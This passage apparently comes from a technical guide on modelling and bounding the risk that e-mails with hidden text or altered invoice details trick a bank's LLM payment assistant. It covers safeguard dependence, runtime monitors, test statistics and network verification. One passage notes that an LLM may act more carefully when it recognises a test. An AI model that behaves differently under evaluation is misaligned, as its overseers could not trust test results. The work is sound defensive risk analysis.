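| Paid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden text, waiting for approver | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Changed details, waiting for approver | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hidden text, past the filter | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Changed details, past the filter | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| New e-mail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

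In round 3, hidden text would give 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and changed details would give 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The program keeps the larger number. Another round doesn't change it, so the answer is 0.006.

The bank expects 200 attack e-mails a year. All the yearly figures here are based on the assumption that each e-mail succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one wrongful payment in the year is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This chance is about 2% if the fraudster can use only hidden text. It rises to about 70% if the fraudster can also choose changed details, even though every safeguard works as well against hidden text as before.

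The e-mails are probably not independent, because a fraudster who finds a wording that works will use it again. The 2% still holds as an upper limit, because the yearly chance can never be more than the sum of the 200 separate chances, which is also 2%, however the e-mails depend on each other. The 70% does depend on the assumption of independence. If the 200 e-mails all succeeded or all failed together, the chance of any fraud in a year would be only 0.6%, but a year with any fraud would have 200 frauds.

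To check the £10,000 formula, the model also has to record how much the fraudsters have taken. If every fraudulent invoice is for £1,800, the total passes £10,000 with the sixth success. The chance of six or more successes with changed details is about 0.0014, which is above the bank's limit of 0.001, so the formula fails. But a fraudster who asks for £10,001 in one invoice needs only one success. If the approver checked that invoice no more carefully than the others, the chance of losing more than £10,000 would be the full 70%. The model should therefore let the attacker choose the amount too.

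Taking the maximum also assumes that the attacker has perfect knowledge. In a standard Markov decision process, he sees the current state each time he chooses an action, including things a real fraudster might not find out, such as whether the filter caught his last e-mail. The computed risk can therefore be higher than the real risk, which is preferable to an underestimate in a safety claim.

### When the iteration stops too early

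The seven-state model has no loops, so its values settle after three rounds. With loops, value iteration may approach the answer without ever reaching it. Suppose the fraudster can keep sending hidden-text e-mails for ever, each with a 0.0001 chance of success, and one round of the iteration covers one e-mail. One of them will eventually succeed, so the true probability is 1. The iteration starts at 0, reaches 0.0001 after the first round and then rises slowly. A program that stops when a round changes the value by less than 0.001 would stop after the first round and report 0.0001. Real tools use far smaller tolerances, but a rarer event can cause the same error.

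Interval iteration avoids this error. It runs a second sequence that starts at 1 in every state except the safe one and decreases, and the true value always lies between the two sequences. In the example, the upper value stays at 1 while the lower one is still near 0, so the user can see that the answer has not converged. The two sequences are guaranteed to meet only if the model has no loop in which the attacker can stay forever. If the attacker can wait indefinitely, for instance, the upper value for waiting remains 1, so a tool has to find and remove such loops first.

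*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) notes that value iteration is the most common method in tools and that some versions have sound accuracy guarantees. Anyone who receives a computed probability as evidence can ask which version produced it. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) extends the proof of accuracy to the program itself, including floating-point rounding.

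Speed is a separate problem. According to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), value iteration can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case, yet it often beats general-purpose solvers on the usual benchmarks. The bank's model for a whole year is tiny, with about a thousand states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build and check such models in Python with the model checker Storm, including models with intervals in place of exact probabilities.

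Researchers have rarely modelled risk probabilistically for LLM agents. Of the studies that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys, only *ProbGuard* (2025) deals with probabilistic safety. It models an agent and its surroundings as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states by chance, and uses the model to predict violations while the agent runs. None of the surveyed studies runs a probabilistic model checker on an agent's plans.

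*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the bank's calculation. Its tool describes each reachable state to an LLM in words, takes the LLM's answer as the action, and gives the resulting model to Storm, which computes the exact probability of a violation. This method works for an LLM that decides from the current state alone. The bank's assistant reads whole e-mail threads, so each possible thread would need its own state, and there are far too many possible threads for that.

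### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying 10%, 5% and 2% is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. The seven-state model has this assumption built in, because it treats all hidden-text e-mails that are "past the filter" alike. But an e-mail that fools the filter may well be better written than most, and so more likely to fool the LLM and the approver too.

A Bayesian network can represent this with one extra variable, the writer's skill. In the invented figures below, one in ten hidden-text e-mails comes from a skilled writer, and the averages are the same as before.

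| E-mails | Share | Filter misses | LLM follows | Approver confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10% | 55% | 32% | 11% |
| Crude | 90% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

For e-mails of the same skill level, the safeguards are independent. A skilled e-mail gets through all three with probability 0.55 × 0.32 × 0.11, or about 0.019, and a crude one with probability 0.00001. The average over all e-mails is about 0.0019, 19 times the earlier figure. A bank that tested each safeguard separately would measure 10%, 5% and 2% in both cases and could not tell them apart.

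The bank could tell them apart by testing the safeguards in sequence. In this example, the LLM follows 18.5% of the e-mails that get past the filter, and the approver confirms 10.5% of the payments that then reach him. Multiplying 10%, 18.5% and 10.5% gives the right answer without assuming that the safeguards fail independently, because each rate covers only the attacks that got past the earlier safeguards. However, few attack e-mails get as far as the approver, so the bank would need to test a great many to estimate his rate.

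Even if the bank doesn't know how the safeguards' failures depend on each other, it can calculate that the chance of all three failing is at most 0.02, the chance that the approver fails. That chance is exactly 0.02 if every e-mail that would fool the approver would also fool the filter and the LLM.

| Hidden text only | Per e-mail | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 0.0001 | 2% |
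| One e-mail in ten is skilled | 0.0019 | 32% |
| Nothing known about dependence | at most 0.02 | at most 98% |

The bound of 0.02 is the approver's failure rate, so the filter and the LLM's refusal add nothing to what the bank can guarantee. They almost certainly help in practice, but to count that help the bank would need evidence about how the safeguards' failures depend on each other. Without it, the bank could guarantee a risk of 2% a year only if one of the safeguards failed on no more than one attack e-mail in 10,000. A person who confirms payments all day seems unlikely to be that reliable.

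### Bounding the risk of a running agent

Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute this kind of bound while an agent runs. Their monitor starts from a graph of how the agent's actions combined uncertain facts.

In their main example, an agent removes confidential data from one file, merges the result with a second file, and wants to send it to an outsider. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case, the removal fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, so the chance is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. A company that blocks any file with a leak risk of 30% or more would block this one based on the worst case, but send it if it assumed independence.

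The gap can be much larger. If an agent runs the same removal tool twice, the tool will probably miss a customer's name the second time if it missed it the first time. So if the tool fails with probability p, the probability that both runs fail stays near p, whereas it would be p² if the failures were independent.

Computing the worst-case risk exactly requires a probability for every combination of true and false facts, which is about a billion combinations for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, fewer than 500 numbers for 30 facts. They then maximise the risk over all tables of these probabilities that pass certain consistency checks. Every real distribution produces a table that passes, so the maximum cannot be lower than the true worst case. It may be higher, because some tables that pass correspond to no real distribution.

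They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded runs of agents that use tools. They left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because they needed the exact answer for comparison. With blocking thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, their monitor blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the threshold and almost never blocked one under it. Sampling that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the risky shell sequences. The calculation took an average of 0.2 seconds for the shell commands and 0.3 seconds for the agent runs, compared with 1 second and 7 seconds for Praline, an earlier tool that also gives sound bounds. Praline was faster on a separate set of problems about cryptographic software.

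The approximation did well in this test, but the results provide little evidence about how often agents leak data. The test compared the approximation with the exact worst case, not with observed leaks, and the researchers randomly generated the failure rates for the shell commands and agent runs.

Assuming independence can also overestimate the risk. When the researchers treated all the input files as positively correlated, up to 39% of the runs that the independent calculation blocked were below the threshold. If sensitive files tend to occur together, more runs contain none, so the chance of at least one is lower. Positive correlation raises the risk for the bank's safeguards, because a fraud succeeds only if all of them fail. An analyst therefore cannot correct for dependence with a fixed safety margin without knowing how the failures combine.

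Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that on long runs their bound can rise to 100% even when each probability is small. The same happens over the bank's year if it drops the assumption that e-mails are independent. The bound for 200 e-mails at 0.02 each is then their sum, 4, which is capped at 100% because it is a probability. Information about dependence lowers the bound, and their method can use it where the user has it.

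### A verified evaluator that gives no frequencies

A risk model does not have to contain probabilities. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) choose not to estimate how often attacks occur or succeed. They start from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and their countermeasures. An assessor inspects a project's files and scores its security controls from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then turn these scores into a "feasibility" from 0 to 3 for each technique. For example, if a core countermeasure to a technique is missing, its feasibility is 3.

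The rules assume one of three attackers: someone who can tamper with the software supply chain, someone who can only send requests to the system, or an insider with access to data. Each can try any number of times, so the result is the same whether fraudsters send the bank two e-mails a year or 20,000. In the bank's own calculation with hidden text and independent safeguards, that increase would raise the chance of a fraud from 0.02% to 86%.

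Huang and colleagues prove four properties of the rules:

- every result stays on the scale from 0 to 3;
- every possible set of scores gives a result;
- the program follows the declared order of the rules;
- a stronger control never makes an attack more feasible.

For each property, a solver checked all possible scores for a violation. It ran 302 searches and found no counterexample. The last property is useful to a regulator because a company should not be able to get a better grade by weakening a control.

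They then applied the rules to five open-source AI projects, covering 54 techniques and the 15 controls that a public code repository can show. In every project, setting as many as eight controls to full strength moved several techniques to the lowest feasibility level. In KServe, a system for running AI models, the number of techniques at that level rose from 2 to 9. But between 19 and 43 techniques per project stayed at the highest feasibility level, because other core controls were still missing from the repositories.

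The proofs apply only after a person has entered the scores. When two assessors separately scored two of the projects, 60% of their scores matched, and all but one of the rest differed by a single level. The exception was whether KServe scans its code for vulnerabilities, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2.

People also have to decide which controls count towards which measure. Huang and colleagues tried a strict version that treats every listed control as indispensable, and it rated all 54 techniques at the highest feasibility in all five projects, both before and after the improvements. This version still satisfies the property about stronger controls, because it takes the lowest of several scores, and the lowest score cannot fall when a control improves. So a set of rules can pass the proofs and still give good and bad projects the same ratings.

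### Threats missing from the model

Verifying a risk model proves that its arithmetic and logic are correct. For the bank, this means that the 2% or the 70% follows from the states, steps and failure rates. For Huang and colleagues, it means that the grades follow from the scores as intended. Verification does not prove that the list of threats is complete. An analyst who considered only hidden text would have a valid proof of 2%, even if fraudsters were already using changed details.

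A catalogue such as ATLAS helps to list the threats, but it is always somewhat out of date. Huang and colleagues used the November 2025 version and recorded this so that others can repeat the assessment. They also left out any technique for which the repository could show no relevant control. That is reasonable when the evidence is a repository, but readers need to know that an ungraded attack may still be feasible.

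The bank can allow for some unknown tricks in its model by giving the fraudster an action that always gets past the filter and the LLM. The approver is then the only safeguard left. If he confirms 5% of such payments, as he does with changed details, the probability of a fraud during the year is over 99.9%. The calculation covers every trick against the filter or the LLM, known or not, that fools the approver at most 5% of the time.

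## Finding and bounding the probabilities in the model

All the failure rates in the bank's risk model so far are invented. A model checker takes these rates as given and will compute a precise answer even from a bad guess. The bank can replace the guesses with estimates based on tests, operating records and expert judgement.

The bank can test its safeguards by sending its own filter and LLM as many hostile e-mails as it likes. Tests cannot show how many attacks fraudsters will send, so for that the bank needs operating records, its own or those of other banks. These records cover real attacks, but only the ones somebody noticed, and they describe the past. Where the bank has neither tests nor records, for instance on how fast fraudsters will take up a trick that appeared last month, it can only ask experts. Their answers can support a plausible range but cannot guarantee it.

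### What a clean test shows

Suppose the bank sends 1,000 hostile e-mails through the filter, the LLM and the approver, and no fraudulent payment goes out. The failure rate could still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

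**p ≈ 3/n**

With 1,000 clean trials, the rate may be as high as 0.3% per attack e-mail. At 200 attack e-mails a year, that rate gives about a 45% chance of at least one fraud in a year. To support the model's figure of 0.0001 for hidden text, the bank needs 29,956 clean trials.

A year without fraud does not rule out a high chance of fraud the next year. If the assistant received 200 attack e-mails in a year and paid no fraudster, the upper bound on the chance that it pays is about 1.5% per attack e-mail. At that rate, if it received another 200 the following year, the chance of at least one fraud would be about 95%.

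Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the "95%" describes the test. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To claim that, the bank also has to state what it believed about the rate before the test.

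The test is also hard to pass. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.0001 has only a 5% chance of completing 29,956 trials without a fraud. A system needs a true rate of about 0.000023 to have an even chance of passing. If one fraud occurs, the bank needs about 47,400 trials in total, with no second fraud, to support the same bound.

### When the bound holds

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the attacks that will really occur, and that the system stays the same.

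Test e-mails are often not independent. A tester might write ten tricks and have a language model reword each one a hundred times. If all the versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the bank has run ten independent trials rather than 1,000, and the bound is 26%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may be correlated, a run without failures can give less confidence than a run with a few. A run without failures may mean that failures are rare, or that they come in clusters that the tests happened to miss, while a few scattered failures make clusters less likely.

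Drawing the trials from the right attacks is harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI tests with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because physics connects the two cases. Deep learning has no theory that connects tested inputs to untested ones in this way. In the paper's example, a chatbot in a toy correctly refuses every dangerous request in a test, but only because all of those requests contain the word "help". It may then answer a request without that word, such as "provide instructions for building a bomb".

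The 3/n bound requires no theory of why the filter fails, as long as the bank draws its trials at random from the e-mails that the filter will meet. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that nobody can currently know whether such a test, however large, indicates future behaviour. Their objection does apply fully when random sampling is impossible, as it is for next year's frauds.

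### Failures too rare to test

Some industries need rates far below 0.0001. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight computer that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

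They also examined two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program in an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by voting. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

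Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the software will run another t hours without failing. Supporting a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours therefore requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation.

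They considered whether other evidence could close the gap. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, well short of near-certainty. They thought that proofs help, but that proofs can contain mistakes and do not close the implementation and model gaps.

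These arguments are about extreme targets, and the bank's target is modest. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly, and the bank's assistant is one. In their calculation, cutting the inputs from ten a second to one a day, while each test still takes a tenth of a second, reduces the test time from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. At ten seconds per e-mail, the bank's filter and LLM could complete 29,956 trials in three and a half days. With the invented rates for hidden text, about 150 payments would reach the approver, who would have to judge them during his ordinary work.

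Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to the test itself, for instance whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, although others had often reported that they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone has the resources to collect.

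Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot bound the failure rate tightly enough for avionics, but asks whether software must be that reliable. The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini had already mentioned one way to avoid needing such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower rate had to add separate safety mechanisms. The bank's equivalent would be a payment rule that holds whatever the LLM does.

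### Adding what the bank already knows

A bank that has good reason to trust its system before the test should need fewer trials. Bayesian statistics allows for this, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Few people can justify one, and when a test has produced no failures, the result depends heavily on the distribution they chose.

Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε, plus a floor that no such system can beat. Many distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a clean test of n trials, the confidence that the rate is at most p then comes to

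θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence in a rate of at most 0.0001, and its goal ε is 0.00001. If it starts 90% confident that it has met the goal, it needs about 8,300 clean trials. At 80% it needs 17,300, and at 50% it needs 32,700, which is more than the 3/n rule requires. The comparison with the 3/n rule is only rough, because "95%" means something different in each method.

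The saving holds only if the 90% figure is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, the bank would need eight such systems, all free of safety faults, to reach 90%. The bank is unlikely to find such a record. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

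Doubt about whether a claimed probability bound holds can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing more faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³ per flight, almost all of it from the types the certifiers got wrong. Surprise-free operation gradually lowers this figure. In the meantime, it helps to have a "backup claim", a weaker bound that holds even if the main claim is false.

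Suppose the bank is 95% sure that hidden text succeeds in at most one in 10,000 e-mails, and sure either way that the approver confirms at most 2% of the payments such text requests. The risk per e-mail is then at most 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.11%. Without the backup claim about the approver, the risk could be about 5%.

### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to turn such bounds into certificates for regulators. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations that the certificate will cover, ε (a different ε from the one in the goal above). The developer then computes an upper bound on the failure rate and passes if the bound is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl treat the choice of δ as a value judgement, much like setting a speed limit, and do not want engineers or developers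 to make it alone. The AI Act, however, lets the provider choose its thresholds.

The computation uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the network's outputs. Applied to the bank's filter, RoMA would take one hostile e-mail that the filter catches, make many small random changes to it, and record the filter's confidence in the wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a change would flip the verdict. This estimate can cover failures too rare to appear in the sample, provided the scores still fit the curve far out in its tail. gRoMA repeats this for many e-mails, averages the results and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

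Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system and a δ of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, but they report no measurements for it and take their accuracy figures from earlier studies. On aviation networks with 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes rather than hours. RoMA estimated a language model's robustness to random typing errors at 94.44%, and the true value was 94.61%.

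An error of up to one percentage point matters little when the failure rate is 5%, but it is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance. An error margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73,000 years at a million samples a second. If no trial fails, about 4.6 billion trials are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹. The δ is also a rate per hour, while the tools measure a rate per image, so someone has to convert one into the other.

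The assumptions about inputs are a bigger problem for the bank. RoMA changes inputs at random, and Levy and Perl state that the certificate does not measure resistance to deliberate attack. It also does not cover inputs outside the agreed range. Text often fails the bell-curve test, and the formal guarantee does not hold when it does. Because gRoMA starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly, a filter that misses 10% of hostile e-mails could still get an excellent score on the other 90%. The bank might use such a certificate to estimate how typing errors affect the filter, but not how often a fraudster gets past it.

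### Why the rates drift

Even a well-measured rate goes out of date, because fraudsters adapt and the e-mails that the bank tested become less typical. If one wording in a thousand gets through, testing random wordings gives a rate of 0.1%, but a fraudster who discovers that wording will send it to every customer.

The bank also changes the system. A new LLM, or a new instruction to the old one, may make the system safer or much worse, and the earlier trials do not show which. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about bug fixes in 1993. They argued that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do, and that only another long run without failures can rule it out. Levy and Perl therefore require a new certificate after every material update. Zhao and colleagues suggest a partial solution for self-driving cars. If a simple safety subsystem without machine learning catches most dangerous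 errors, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. The bank's payment gate could be such a subsystem for frauds that its rules cover.

The way a system is used can also change. If a bank opens the assistant to business customers, who receive more invoices from strangers, the assistant will see different e-mails and the approvers will probably be more hurried. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

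A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. For example, test e-mails might all use made-up company names and account numbers from a reserved range. If the LLM is more careful with such e-mails, even a million clean trials would show only how it behaves under test. The bank can make the tests harder to recognise by mixing copies of real attacks into ordinary mail and blocking any resulting payments at the last step. Approvers should not know which payments are tests either, since people are also more careful when watched.

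Waiting for frauds is a poor way to notice drift. If the success rate rose tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, the bank would still have an 82% chance of a year without fraud. Failures of individual safeguards are more frequent, so they reveal a change sooner. Each week, bank staff could check a random sample of the e-mails the filter let through and count the hostile ones.

### Asking experts

Risk analysts follow a fixed procedure to question experts about quantities that nobody can measure or look up. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage in dollars.

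They first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, using incident records and case studies, and had a specialist review each risk model. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two public hacking tests. For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts gave these estimates in two rounds and discussed their disagreements in between. For the other eight, language models gave the estimates in place of experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

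The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, explains that the question format is meant to reduce overconfidence. A computer then draws values at random from each expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. Pooling the results gives a distribution of yearly damage that still shows the experts' disagreement.

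The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 1. Their estimates also spread further apart as the AI's assumed abilities grew. The simulated experts' probabilities were similar to the human ones, but their quantities were often lower, which made the total risk lower. Their estimates also had less uncertainty, which is not reassuring given how widely the human experts disagreed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They hope that publishing the numbers will let critics point to the estimate they dispute.

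Suppose five experts predict that a bank will receive 50, 100, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 hidden-text e-mails next year, and each e-mail has a 0.0001 probability of causing a fraud. The middle prediction gives a 2% chance of at least one fraud. All five predictions give chances from 0.5% to 39%, with an average of about 10%. A bank that reports only the middle result leaves out most of the risk, so it should show each expert's answer.

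The hacking tests are a weak guide to the bank's kind of fraud. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither test measures social engineering (tricking people), although their phishing model depends on it. They had to assume that skill at hacking tasks partly indicates skill at deception.

### Carrying ranges through the model

The bank can put ranges into its model in place of single numbers. Suppose it has measured each safeguard on 100 attacks that got past the earlier ones, and the results match the invented rates exactly. The standard 95% intervals are then:

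| | Hidden text | Changed details |
|---|---|---|
| Filter misses it | 4.9–17.6% | 49.7–69.7% |
| LLM follows it | 1.6–11.3% | 12.7–29.2% |
| Approver confirms it | 0.2–7.0% | 1.6–11.3% |
| Fraud, per e-mail | 0.0002–0.14% | 0.10–2.3% |
| Fraud, per year | 0.04–24% | 19–99% |

The last two rows come from multiplying all the low ends of the intervals and then all the high ends, again assuming 200 independent e-mails a year. Using single figures instead of intervals gave 2% a year for hidden text and 70% for changed details. Each high end has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so we can be at least 85% confident that all six are high enough. A bank that wants 95% confidence in the whole calculation needs wider intervals or more trials.

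The ranges also show where more testing would help. If the bank knew that the approver confirms exactly 5% of payments with changed details, the yearly range would shrink from 19–99% to 47–87%. But to measure his rate on 100 hidden-text payments that reach him in the normal way, the bank would have to send about 20,000 e-mails.

In larger models, the worst case is not always at the high ends of the ranges, because the probabilities of all possible next steps must add up to 1. Suppose the approver confirms a fraudulent payment with probability 2–7%, passes it to a colleague with probability 10–30%, and otherwise rejects it, with probability 60–85%. The colleague confirms half of the payments he receives. The program first gives each outcome its minimum probability, which uses up 72%. It then assigns the remaining 28% to the most dangerous outcomes first, with 5 percentage points going to "confirm",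 20 to "colleague" and the last 3 to "reject". The worst case is 0.07 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 22%. In value iteration, the program repeats this step for every state in every round, alongside the attacker's choice of action.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses conservative Bayesian estimates, of the kind Zhao and colleagues describe, as the model's probabilities for failures that are unlikely to occur in any test. The model checker then uses a cautious probability where counting failures would have given zero.

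When the model gives the chance of fraud as a range, checking a property such as "the chance of any fraud in a year is at most 10%" has three possible results. The property holds if the high end of the range is at most 10%, fails if the low end is above 10%, and is undecided otherwise. For a fraudster limited to hidden text, the bank's result is undecided, and more trials might settle it. If he can also send changed details, the low end is 19%, so the property fails and the bank should improve its safeguards before paying for more tests.

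## Proving properties of a trained network

Tests and statistical certificates can show the bank that its e-mail filter rarely fails, but they always leave some chance of failure. For a trained network, a program called a verifier can sometimes rule out failure for every input in a region, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody has tried. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the problem in its usual form. Given a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, the verifier has to show that

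**for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S**

Networks compute with numbers, so X is a set of lists of numbers. For a photo, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. For an e-mail, a program first has to convert the text into a list of fixed length, called an embedding.

The most common property is local robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. The label doesn't have to be correct, so a filter that labels every e-mail "harmless" is locally robust everywhere, for any δ. Each proof covers only the inputs near one x, so a bank with 1,000 known hostile e-mails needs 1,000 proofs, and these don't cover e-mails unlike any of those. Katz and colleagues also define a global version that applies to all inputs. To prove it, the verifier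 has to compare two copies of the network, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny filter turns each e-mail into two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes a score y from them:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The filter lets an e-mail through only if y is above 0.3. The hidden units h₁ and h₂ are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. A known hostile e-mail has x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, so its score y is 0 and the filter blocks it. The bank wants to prove that the filter would still block it if x₁ and x₂ each changed by up to 0.1. The property to prove is therefore that y is at most 0.3 whenever x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

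The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. The largest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so h₁ is at most 0.2. The largest possible value of x₁ + x₂ − 1 is also 0.2, so h₂ is at most 0.2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 0.4.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4, and h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.6, so no input can produce both, and the true maximum of y is 0.2. A verifier that uses only interval arithmetic must return "unknown". It is sound, because whatever it proves is true, but incomplete, because it fails to prove some true properties.

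A verifier that is complete but unsound is easy to build. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that a program can search for a counterexample and return "true" whenever it finds none. The program accepts every true property, but it also accepts a false one whenever the search misses a counterexample.

Branch and bound makes a sound method more precise by dividing the region into parts and bounding each part separately.

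| Part of the region | h₁ at most | h₂ at most | y at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 0.4 to 0.5, x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6, x₂ from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6, x₂ from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The three parts cover the whole region and y is at most 0.3 in each, which proves the property. If the bound for some part had been too high, the verifier would have split that part again or searched it for a real counterexample.

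A verifier can also split on the hidden units. Each ReLU either passes on its input or outputs 0. Once the verifier has fixed which of these happens for every unit, y becomes a simple formula whose maximum is easy to find.

| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ − 1 | 0.2 |
| Positive | Zero or negative | x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 |
| Zero or negative | Positive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.2 |
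| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

These four cases give the exact maximum, 0.2.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. The input to each ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and on that range the ReLU's output is never above the straight line joining its two end points. So h₁ is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, and h₂ is at most 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x₂ cancels out, leaving y ≤ x₁ − 0.3. So y is at most 0.3, which proves the property without splitting. To prove a stricter limit, such as 0.25, the verifier would still have to split.

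### Why exact answers are expensive

Two ReLUs gave four cases, and n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A verifier can usually skip most of these because many ReLUs stay in one state throughout the region, but no known method is fast on every network.

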